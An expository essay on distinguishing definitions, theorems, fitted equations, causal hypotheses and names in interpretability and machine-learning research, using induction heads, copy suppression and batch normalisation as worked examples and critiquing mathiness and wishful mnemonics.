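# Standards for formal and mathematical claims about neural network behaviour

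## What counts as a formal claim about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections on data. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the function between input and output, and they report their findings in equations, theorems and technical terms. A formal claim is any statement about a network that uses an equation, a theorem or a technical term presented as having an exact meaning. Anyone with the network can check some of these claims against it, but others are mathematical only in appearance, a fault known as mathiness.

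After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a single function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the full list of weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that an experimenter can record every weight and every intermediate value, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity. Vague claims are therefore harder to justify about a network than about a brain, which cannot be measured as completely.

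### The parts and the tools

The function is a chain of simpler functions called layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers and outputs new ones. The numbers that the layers produce for a given input are called its activations, and unlike the weights, they depend on that input.

Most of the claims below concern the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described its inner workings in terms of a residual stream. This is a running total, one vector per token position, to which each part of the network adds its output. At position $i$ the total is

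$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i),$$

where the first two terms encode the token and its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what an earlier part $c$ has added. The equation is exact, because addition is how the designers wired the layers together.

Two sorts of part do the adding. Blocks of neurons, called MLPs, work on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over the current and earlier positions $j$, takes the weighted average of what it finds there, and multiplies the result by fixed matrices:

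$$h(x)_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j.$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ determine where the head attends, while the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it writes from the positions it attends to. Much of the confusion about copying comes from measuring only one of these and making claims about both.

Researchers study these parts with a few standard tools. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Even the conclusion that the information is present needs care. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount that many early probes appeared to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Ablation removes a part's output, or replaces it with zero or its average value, to see how behaviour changes. Activation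 patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the copied activations carried something that affects the output.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. A feature is a direction or subspace in the network's activations and often stands for a concept, though authors differ on the exact meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to reconstruct those activations as a combination of a few learned features. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this method assumes the original network combines its features linearly and uses few at a time, and that its results still need resource-intensive causal checks.

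### One sentence, five claims

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers and 144 attention heads, and interpretability researchers have studied it extensively. Suppose someone says that head 5.5, the head numbered 5 in layer 5, "copies earlier tokens." Readers could interpret that statement in five different ways.

| Kind of statement | The sentence, rewritten | What would make it wrong or useless |
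|---|---|---|
| Definition | A head copies if, on repeated random text, it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. | It cannot be false. It is useless if two people can apply it and disagree, or if it misses the behaviour they care about. |
| Theorem | For every token in the vocabulary, when this head attends to that token alone, its output raises that token's logit. | A single counterexample, or a gap in the proof. It is useless if its assumptions fail in the running network. |
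| Fitted equation | Heads that copy first appear in training after a number of updates that a formula gives in advance. | New training runs that miss the curve. It is useless without a stated range. |
| Causal hypothesis | The network repeats earlier text partly because of this head. | Ablating the head does no more harm than ablating a random one. |
| Name | This is a copying head. | It cannot be false either. It is useless if nobody can tell which other heads it covers. |

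Elhage and colleagues tested whether an attention head copies by checking whether the matrix that maps each attended token to its effect on every logit has positive eigenvalues. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. The researchers acknowledged that copying was hard to define, and that a matrix can pass the test while lowering the logits of some of the tokens it should copy.

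Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, conceded that the earlier work had been vague about what an induction head is, and defined it by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and must raise that token's logit (copying). To score copying, they generated 25 random tokens, computed the head's direct effect on each logit, subtracted the mean, discarded the negative values, and found what share of the remainder went to the attended token. They then rescaled this share to run from −1 to 1. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name, tested head 5.5 for both behaviours. The head was among the five that matched prefixes best and among the twenty that contributed most to the next token.

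The definition has no cut-off. Olsson and colleagues say that the scores form a continuum, and one of their examples, a head that helps with translation, scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Later researchers chose their own cut-offs. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts heads that score above 0.3. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) takes the top 2% of heads in each layer by copy score. Under this rule, any network has induction heads, even one with random weights.

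*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes its induction score from attention alone. This change matters because a score that ignores what a head writes cannot distinguish heads that copy earlier tokens from heads that suppress them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that the main function of head 10.7, in the same GPT-2 small, is to attend back to earlier tokens and lower their logits.

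McDougall and colleagues' work on head 10.7 also shows what a theorem about a single head would involve. Because the weights are fixed and the vocabulary is finite, a statement about every token can be checked by a long calculation. They did this and found that for 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten that the head suppresses most. The claim that head 10.7 strongly suppresses whatever it attends to is therefore quite a good summary, but it is false as a theorem. The calculation assumes that the head attends to only one position and that this position holds information about only one token. On real text, the figure was 78.2% in cases where the head's attention was strong.

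Most published theorems are about whole classes of networks. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turn the behaviour into an exact task: for each token, output whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this on inputs of length $n$ only if the product of the number of heads, the width of the vectors and the bits of precision grows at least in proportion to $n$. In the proof, Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. A small one-layer transformer that solved the task would let Alice send Bob a message shorter than $k$ bits from which he could recover any bit, which is impossible. Two layers with one head each are enough to solve the task. The proof is short and complete, but its result doesn't apply to head 5.5, which is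 in a twelve-layer network.

A proof that a network can perform a task does not show that a trained network will perform it. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy binary strings exactly, up to a length that depends on how large its weights are allowed to be. They then asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings well within their input limits. All three failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, and accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%.

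An equation fitted to data makes no claim to necessity. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with various batch sizes $B$ (sequences per update) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sequence), noted when prefix-matching scores took off, and fitted three numbers by least squares:

$$U = e^{13.26}\, B^{-0.37}\, C^{-0.62}.$$

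Here $U$ is the number of weight updates before induction heads form. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Across the training runs, predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. This is a good claim even without an explanation of the exponents, because the next training run can refute it.

For sequences of 16 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 9 million tokens, but models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on such short sequences had formed none after a billion. That case lies outside the range they state, so the claim has to include the range. They also misdescribe the range, calling 50 million to 7 billion parameters more than three orders of magnitude when it is a factor of 140, or slightly over two orders of magnitude.

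Most people probably read "this head copies earlier tokens" as a causal hypothesis, and testing it requires an intervention. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) tests copying in GPT-2 small with blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. The network can predict the second block only by copying, so the drop in its prediction error from the first block to the second measures copying. Wang then froze chosen heads at their average output. Freezing the model's five induction heads removed 60.8% of the drop. Freezing a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, while freezing random groups matched for size and layer removed a median of 1.9%. These results clearly support the claim that induction heads contribute to copying, but not the claim that they account for all of it in GPT-2 small, let alone that a single head does.

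Ablation can overstate how much a behaviour depends on one component. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports removing the top induction head from Pythia-70m, a small open model, and then the MLP block in the same layer. Removing the MLP did more damage (2.16 against 1.41 on the study's measure of learning from context), so the study narrowed its claim. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. If an experimenter ablates a head that copies, a suppressor such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small has nothing left to suppress, and the damage looks smaller than it should. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of such self-repair to GPT-2 small's suppressing heads in one narrow task.

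Applying a name to part of a network asserts nothing until the name is defined. In Olsson and colleagues' work, an "induction head" is a part of a trained network, but in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) it is a function from strings to strings, which a network might or might not compute. "Copy head" is more confusing, because *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses it for a head that attends one position back, and an induction head relies on such a head in an earlier layer. The meaning of "mechanistic" has also drifted, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four senses, one of which describes a paper's authors rather than its methods.

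### Why the difference matters in practice

Researchers can build on each other's claims only if they know what kind of claim each one is. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies ten "opinion heads" in a Llama model that respond when a prompt names a preferred answer. These could have been ordinary induction heads under a new label. Olsson and colleagues had published a two-part test for induction heads, so the study could run it on all 1,024 heads. Seven passed both parts, but none of the ten opinion heads did. All ten scored at chance on copying, so a definition based on attention alone would have left out the most useful half of the evidence.

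Mistakes matter more when a safety decision rests on the claim. Simon and colleagues remark that it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe. A description that confuses two kinds of claim may be worse than none. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives an example, though it is not about safety. In one experiment, training penalised high prefix-matching scores. At two settings of the penalty, the scores fell but the models still learned to repeat random sequences, by reading from positions one step away from those the score covers. An inspector who mistook the definition for the causal claim would have wrongly certified those models as unable to copy.

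## When an equation says something about a network

Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form relates counts that anyone can read off a training log. Many other equations about networks give an experimenter nothing to measure. A reader can usually find out why without running anything, by checking four conditions:

- Every symbol has a type (a number, a vector, a set), a domain (the values it may take) and a procedure for computing it.
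- Terms that the equation adds together have compatible units.
- The writer counts the free parameters, which are the constants the equation leaves open, and states the procedure that fixes them.
- The equation rules out some result that an experimenter could observe.

An equation can meet all four and still be wrong, but someone can then find the error. Elhage and colleagues' equation for the residual stream does well on all four. Its terms are vectors of the same width, a program can record them all, and the equation has no constants to fit. It would be false of any network whose recorded parts did not add up to the recorded total.

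### A formula that fails and one that works

Consider an invented formula:

$$\text{coherence} = a \times \text{recursion depth} + b \times \text{semantic density}.$$

The equation looks like an ordinary regression, and most readers will have some idea of what it is about, but its terms are ambiguous. A standard transformer runs each of its layers once per token, in order, and no layer calls itself, so it is unclear what "recursion depth" refers to. It could mean the number of layers, the number of output tokens the model has read back as input, or the depth of nested clauses in the prompt. For a 200-token reply by GPT-2 small to a plain question, these would be roughly 12, 200 and 1. "Semantic density" could mean active SAE features per token or bits of information per token. "Coherence" could be a property of the text or of the activations, and it may or may not have a maximum. Two people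 with the same network and prompt would probably be unable to compute a value, and if they did, their values would differ.

Suppose the inventor measures depth in layers and density in bits per token. These quantities have different units, so they can be added only if $a$ converts layers into coherence and $b$ converts bits per token into coherence, as the constants do in any regression. The sizes of $a$ and $b$ then depend on the units chosen. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, depth seems to matter more than density. If the inventor measures density in nats instead (one nat is about 1.44 bits), $b$ becomes 0.72 and density seems to matter more, although the predictions are the same.

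The constants can also be chosen to fit the data. If one prompt has depth 1 and density 2, another has depth 3 and density 1, and human raters give them coherence scores of 8 and 9, then $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ fit perfectly. If the scores were 8 and 4, $a = 0$ and $b = 4$ would fit perfectly. Testing the formula requires a third prompt, with $a$ and $b$ fixed beforehand. The unsettled meanings of depth and density act as further parameters. Three readings of depth and two of density give six formulas, so an inventor who reports the best of the six has fitted more than two constants. Having many constants is not a fault in itself; the Chinchilla scaling equation, which predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, has five.

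If nobody measures coherence separately, the formula rules out no possible result. It is then only a definition of coherence, and it is a poor definition because people cannot agree on how to apply it.

Perhaps the inventor wanted to know how far a network's activations point the same way. That has a simple measure. Record the activation vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ at one named layer, for $n$ tokens, and compute

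$$R = \frac{\lVert \sum_i h_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert}.$$

$R$ has no units or free parameters. As long as some activation is non-zero, it lies between 0 (the vectors cancel out) and 1 (they all point the same way). For example, the vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, −5) each have length 5, and their sum, (7, 2), has length about 7.28, so $R = 7.28/15 ≈ 0.49$. For a large number $n$ of vectors with unrelated directions, $R$ would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 for a hundred vectors.

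$R$ is only a definition, but it lets us state hypotheses that could turn out false, such as "$R$ at layer 6 is higher for a paragraph than for the same words shuffled". The comparison with shuffled words is needed because a network that adds the same large vector to every activation would score highly on any text. $R$ also leaves out much of what people mean by coherent writing, so it would be a mistake to call it "coherence".

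*Understanding Batch Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) reports measurements of the same form. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the slope of the loss (the network's error score) with respect to that weight. In the paper's 110-layer image classifier, each gradient is a sum of contributions $d_k$, one for each position in each image of the batch, and each contribution is an activation multiplied by a slope. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues compared $\sum_k |d_k|$ with $|\sum_k d_k|$ before training, in networks with and without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations. The first divided by the second is $1/R$ for vectors with one component.

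| Layer | Ratio with batch normalisation | $R$ | Ratio without | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 251.8 | 0.004 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 54 | 112.8 | 0.009 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 90 | 40.7 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Without batch normalisation, most contributions push a weight the same way whatever the image shows, but with it they nearly cancel. If the batches held 128 images, as is usual for this network, layer 18 sums about 131,000 contributions per weight, and random signs would give a ratio of around 360. The measured ratio of 251.8 is fairly close. Readers can also use the published sums to find a mistake in the text. Bjorck and colleagues write that the two sums generally agree to within a factor of 2 without batch normalisation, but two of their three ratios are above 2.

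### Mathiness

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) borrows the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer for writing that tangles formal and informal claims. Romer had complained of "ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". Vague definitions can hide a problem in the theory, and apparent technical depth can make a weak argument in the prose seem stronger. The coherence formula allows both, because a reader who doubts either the equation or the intuition about coherent text can fall back on the other.

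Lipton and Steinhardt discuss an example close to the invented formula. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the growth rate of a machine's intelligence equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. They object that words like "intelligence" combine several meanings, and that the equation assumes without argument that a single number can measure each quantity. It is reasonable to say that progress is faster with more effort and less resistance, but the equation also implies that doubling the effort doubles the rate, which would need measurements to support it.

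Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced postdoc told him a paper needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewers behave, not defending the practice. That pressure can produce spurious theorems, which lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claim. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little bearing on the proposed algorithm. Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used method for training networks. It included a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and other researchers later found the proof to be wrong. Adam remained popular, which suggests that people weren't using it because of the theorem. Sanford and colleagues'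 theorem about one-layer transformers is different because the theorem is itself the paper's claim.

Other claims are only partly formal. A paper on why networks are hard to train cited a result from physics to claim that, in high dimensions, nearly all local minima have an error close to the best possible. Lipton and Steinhardt could not tell whether this meant that the gap between the error at these minima and the best possible error vanishes as the dimension grows, or only that it is small at typical settings. The two readings need different evidence, and stating the claim as a theorem would have made clear which one the writers meant. Papers also cite theorems for claims that the theorems do not imply. For example, writers often use the "no free lunch" theorem to excuse methods without guarantees, although it does not rule out methods with guarantees.

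Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that writers ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or get a system working. The same question is useful for a theorem.

### Eriksson's meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether an irrelevant equation makes research look better. The 200 participants were American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience reading research. Each read abstracts from two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications.

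Each participant rated both abstracts, one of which ended with an extra sentence that gave an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted the equation from a paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract. Half the participants saw it in the abstract of the foraging study and half in the abstract of the criminal records study, so a difference in quality between the two abstracts could not produce the result. The outcome was each person's rating of the abstract with the equation minus their rating of the other one.

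| Field of degree | Participants | Mean advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is modest. Individual differences had a standard deviation of 21 points, so a 95% interval for the mean runs from about 2 to 8. The effect differed between fields (p = 0.006) and was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. The 16 people with medical degrees averaged +3.0, which cannot establish Eriksson's conclusion that people with such degrees did not show the effect.

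Eriksson points out that the experiment did not test why the fields differ. Mathematical training is the obvious explanation, but people with science degrees differ from others in many ways. In a related 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. This is consistent with the general idea that expertise helps, although it does not replicate the result with equations.

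The 4.7-point advantage may not apply to machine learning, whose reviewers mostly belong to the group that showed no advantage. Lipton's postdoc may still have been right about these reviewers. An overloaded reviewer may give credit for a theorem without working through it, whereas Eriksson's participants had only one line of symbols to judge. Eriksson's result matters more for readers outside the field, including those who now encounter whole theories of AI written with language models.

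### Internal covariate shift

Mathematically trained readers accepted one loose explanation for years. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that takes each activation $x$, subtracts its mean over the current batch of training examples, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta.$$

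Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Anyone can compute every symbol. With this method, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

The explanation was much less exact. When training changes the early layers, the later layers receive differently distributed inputs and have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change in the distribution of activations internal covariate shift, and they credited their method with reducing it. They never specified how to measure the distance between distributions, so Lipton and Steinhardt ask which measure they meant. If only the mean and variance of $\hat{x}$ count, batch normalisation removes the shift by construction, and no experiment could show otherwise. The joint distribution can still change, as Ioffe and Szegedy acknowledge, so a measure that covers all of it could still show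 a shift. The learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can also move the mean and variance of the layer's output during training. A later paper nevertheless called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, supplied a definition that people could compute. Training calculates a gradient for every layer and then moves all the layers at once, so each gradient is slightly out of date by the time the other layers have moved. They took the gradient for layer $i$ at step $t$, moved only the earlier layers, and recomputed it on the same batch:

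$$\text{shift}_{t,i} = \lVert G_{t,i} - G'_{t,i} \rVert_2,$$

$$G_{t,i} = \nabla_{W_i} \mathcal{L}\big(W_1^{(t)}, \dots, W_k^{(t)}\big),$$

$$G'_{t,i} = \nabla_{W_i} \mathcal{L}\big(W_1^{(t+1)}, \dots, W_{i-1}^{(t+1)}, W_i^{(t)}, \dots, W_k^{(t)}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $W_i$ contains the weights of layer $i$. If batch normalisation reduced the shift, $G$ and $G'$ should have been closer together with it than without it. In an image classifier, they were about as far apart or further. In a 25-layer linear network, the plain version showed almost no shift. The version with batch normalisation trained far better, even though its gradients before and after the move were nearly uncorrelated.

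A defender could fairly object that Ioffe and Szegedy were writing about distributions, while this definition is about gradients. Santurkar and colleagues also ran an experiment on distributions. They trained the classifier plain, with batch normalisation, and with batch normalisation followed by noise. The noise rescaled and shifted every normalised activation by random amounts, and the distribution of those amounts changed at each training step. An activation's average shift could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, where the normalised activations have a standard deviation of 1. The noisy version's distributions were less stable than the plain network's, but it trained almost as well as the version with batch normalisation alone and much better than the plain network.

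The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so unstable inputs can do harm. In the noisy network with normalisation, each later normalisation layer probably removed part of the noise. But the weights directly after the noise still received shifting inputs at every step, and under the original explanation this should have removed most of the network's advantage. A small shift does not guarantee good training either. *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that when gradients vanish, the shift disappears completely and the network does not train effectively.

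Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation works by making the loss smoother, so that a gradient stays accurate over a longer step. They proved a bound for a single layer:

$$\lVert \nabla_{y} \widehat{\mathcal{L}} \rVert^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2} \left( \lVert \nabla_{y} \mathcal{L} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{m} \langle \mathbf{1}, \nabla_{y} \mathcal{L} \rangle^2 - \tfrac{1}{m} \langle \nabla_{y} \mathcal{L}, \hat{y} \rangle^2 \right).$$

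In this bound, $y$ is one of the layer's outputs across a batch of $m$ examples, $\hat{y}$ is its normalised version, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\widehat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the loss with batch normalisation. The subtracted terms can only lower the bound. The factor in front lowers it only if $\sigma$ is larger than $\gamma$, and Santurkar and colleagues support that condition with the observation that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice.

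The smoothness measurements by Santurkar and colleagues depended on a free parameter. "Effective smoothness" is the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance along the direction of a training step, and the researcher has to choose the distance over which to measure it. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that, for the linear network, they had used a distance 30 times longer than the actual training steps. Over the length of an actual step, effective smoothness was the same with and without batch normalisation, close to 2 divided by the step size. The difference at longer distances might still explain why batch normalisation allows larger steps, as the 2021 paper notes.

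Larger steps seem to account for most of the benefit of batch normalisation. Bjorck and colleagues trained their classifier with it at a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 for 165 passes through the data. Without it, the network needed a rate of 0.0001 and about 2,400 passes. When they trained the normalised network at 0.0001, it did no better than the plain one. They attribute the tolerance for large steps to the repeated rescaling, which prevents activations from growing out of control with depth. Normalising only the output of the last block gave about two-thirds of the improvement.

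Another account concerns the length of the weight vector. Multiplying all the weights before a normalisation layer by 10 leaves the layer's output essentially unchanged, so only the vector's direction affects the output. Gradient steps then lengthen the vector, and the longer it is, the less a step of a given size changes its direction. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, proved that with such weights, gradient descent approaches a point of zero gradient even at a fixed learning rate such as 0.3, at a speed that matches the best bound for well-tuned rates.

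The same machinery can cause trouble later in training. In *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved that batch normalisation can let a linear model train smoothly for a while and then destabilise its training. Their result is a useful contrast to a spurious theorem because they state its limits. The instability never starts below one threshold and does start above another that is four times higher (up to a stated limit), and they explain that the gap between the two comes from the proof and not from the network. They also write that the paper should not be read as a general explanation of loss spikes in neural networks.

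Researchers still don't agree on why batch normalisation works. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) calls the mechanism behind normalisation layers largely unexplained, and offers a proof that stacking them can sharply limit how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in its input. The proof covers feedforward networks whose activations vary widely, and Than expects it to extend to transformers. Transformers may not need normalisation at all. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces their normalisation layers with a fixed-shape curve that uses no means or variances, and reports better results on images, speech and DNA.

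The original explanation is still taught. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, introduces batch normalisation as a way to resolve internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a set of lecture notes, treats the covariate-shift and smoothing explanations as complementary but calls the smoothing one easier to test.

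### Does loose mathematics help discovery?

Ioffe and Szegedy could reply that their explanation was useful because it led them to a method that nearly everyone adopted. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave them its Test of Time Award in 2025. If they had waited for a distance measure and a noise experiment, the field might have gone without the method for another three years.

Lipton and Steinhardt take this kind of objection seriously. Readers of their drafts compared research to stochastic gradient descent, which takes noisier steps than exact gradient descent but usually converges sooner. They grant that the 2012 paper that began the deep learning boom in image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately, that some later proved unnecessary, and that the tests were perhaps not worth waiting for. They would rather see an idea published in a way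 that breaks their rules than not published at all.

But speculation is easy to label. The paper that introduced dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training, compares it at length with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation", and this did not delay the method. Ioffe and Szegedy could have put internal covariate shift under the same heading without changing their method or results, and later writers would have had less excuse for repeating the explanation as fact. The explanation may also have narrowed the search for alternatives, since someone who believed it would have had little reason to try methods that made the distributions of activations less stable. Santurkar and colleagues tried other ways of rescaling activations that made the distributions less stable than in a plain network, and these trained about as well as batch normalisation.

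The defence also depends on what accompanies the loose idea. Ioffe and Szegedy published an exact algorithm and a training speed that others could check, so people kept using the method after its explanation was questioned. The coherence formula has no accompanying algorithm or measurement, so if its intuition is wrong, nothing else in it is worth keeping.

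## Invented names for parts of a network

In the coherence formula, "recursion depth" referred to nothing definite in a transformer. A name can have the same fault outside an equation. Some names for parts of a network are only labels that identify a part, such as "head 5.5" in GPT-2 small. Others also make a claim about the part's role, for example that it copies earlier tokens. Only the role claim can be false, though a label can fail to refer to anything. "Induction head" both identifies a kind of part and implies a role, so a writer who gives evidence only that such heads exist can still leave readers believing something about what they are for.

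Even plain labels can be inconsistent. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 40-layer model that matches abstract patterns. Their text puts it in layer 26 but their table puts it in layer 8, so a reader can't tell which head they mean.

### Where names come from

Engineers name the modules they design. "Attention head" and "MLP" correspond to particular lines of code, so it is clear that a transformer has them. The names may still suggest more than the code shows. Attention in a transformer is a weighted average, and reading the code is not enough to tell whether it resembles attention in people.

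Names for parts that researchers find after training need more support than names for parts defined in the code. GPT-2's code does not define induction heads. Some heads acquired induction behaviour in training, and "induction head" refers to them only because someone has stated a procedure for finding them. The same is true of the "name mover heads" that researchers found in GPT-2 small.

Some names refer to nothing in the network. Suppose someone writes that a chatbot's Recursive Identity Kernel, or RIK, keeps its personality stable. No engineer built such a module, though the capitals and acronym make it look like one. A simple check is to ask for code that takes in the network and returns the part's weights or output. This code takes a few lines for an attention head, and induction heads require a scoring routine and a cut-off. Nobody can write it for the RIK because nobody has said how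 to find the RIK. The acronym adds nothing to the claim that the chatbot's personality is stable, which may well be true and could be tested by questioning the chatbot on different days.

### Wishful mnemonics

The complaint about names is much older than deep learning. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine's short summary, which has the same title, explains that such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. Wishful mnemonics need not be about minds, and McDermott spent three pages on "is a", a common name for links between concepts in a database.

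Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The programmer chooses the names, and the computer runs the program in the same way whatever they are.
2. Calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is therefore no evidence that the program understands anything.
3. People take the name as evidence anyway, and the programmer is the person most likely to do so.
4. A programmer who relies on the name has therefore assumed the very thing that needed showing.

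McDermott's remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implements "some part of understanding". A programmer with good evidence could pass this test and then restore the old name, but the test doesn't specify what evidence would be good enough. The third step is a claim about psychology, which McDermott supported with examples, not experiments.

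Interpretability researchers already have neutral labels like G0034, because every attention head has a number. If a writer changes "the induction head infers what comes next" to "head 5.5 infers what comes next", a reader is more likely to ask what "infers" means. If it means that the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit, the writer can say so and drop "infers" without losing any meaning.

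*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applies McDermott's argument to modern systems. One example is a remark by David Silver, the lead researcher on the Go program AlphaGo, that AlphaGo did not think it would win until towards the end of a game. AlphaGo computes an estimate of its chance of winning, so Silver could have given that number instead. Mitchell argues that such words mislead the public and journalists, and can unconsciously influence experts too, even if experts use them as shorthand and don't take them literally.

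Mitchell extends the argument to tests. Researchers named datasets after skills such as reading comprehension, programs outscored people on them, and the press reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Some of those programs used statistical shortcuts in the questions. Language models have become far more capable since 2021, but the name of a test is no better evidence of a program's skill than it was then.

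The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes Phil Agre, who wrote in the 1990s that the practical aim of AI was to build systems whose workings people could narrate with words like "planning" and "reasoning". AI researchers' standard answer to this sort of criticism was that anyone who disliked a formal definition of planning could write another and build a system with it. That answer is reasonable up to a point, because a disputed definition is easier to improve than an undefined word. But Agre thought the vagueness made methods seem widely applicable when particular uses depended on wild assumptions, and kept designers from imagining alternatives.

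### How technical words go wrong

Lipton and Steinhardt's essay on mathiness also describes three kinds of misused language. One is the suggestive definition, which gives a technical meaning to a word with attractive everyday associations and so implies those associations without arguing for them. Examples include "thought vectors" and, as names for training techniques, "curiosity" and "fear". Once such a term is established, every later paper will confuse readers whether it uses the term or replaces it. Papers on fairness have also borrowed legal terms such as "disparate impact" for simple statistics, which could lead policymakers to think that a model can satisfy an ethical requirement more easily than it can.

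Writers can also give a new meaning to a term that already has an exact one. "Deconvolution" originally meant reversing a convolution (a kind of sliding weighted sum), but deep learning papers now use it for a different operation that enlarges an image. In statistics, "covariate shift" meant that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The batch normalisation paper used it for any change in the distribution of inputs, and by 2018 a Google Scholar search for the term returned that paper first.

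The third kind is the suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that combines several meanings. "Generalisation" can mean doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data, or doing well in a different population. A researcher who shows the first and calls it "generalisation" can easily seem to have shown the second. Suitcase words cause confusion in technical arguments, but Lipton and Steinhardt accept them in some other settings. They suggest, for example, that "artificial intelligence" is a good name for a university department.

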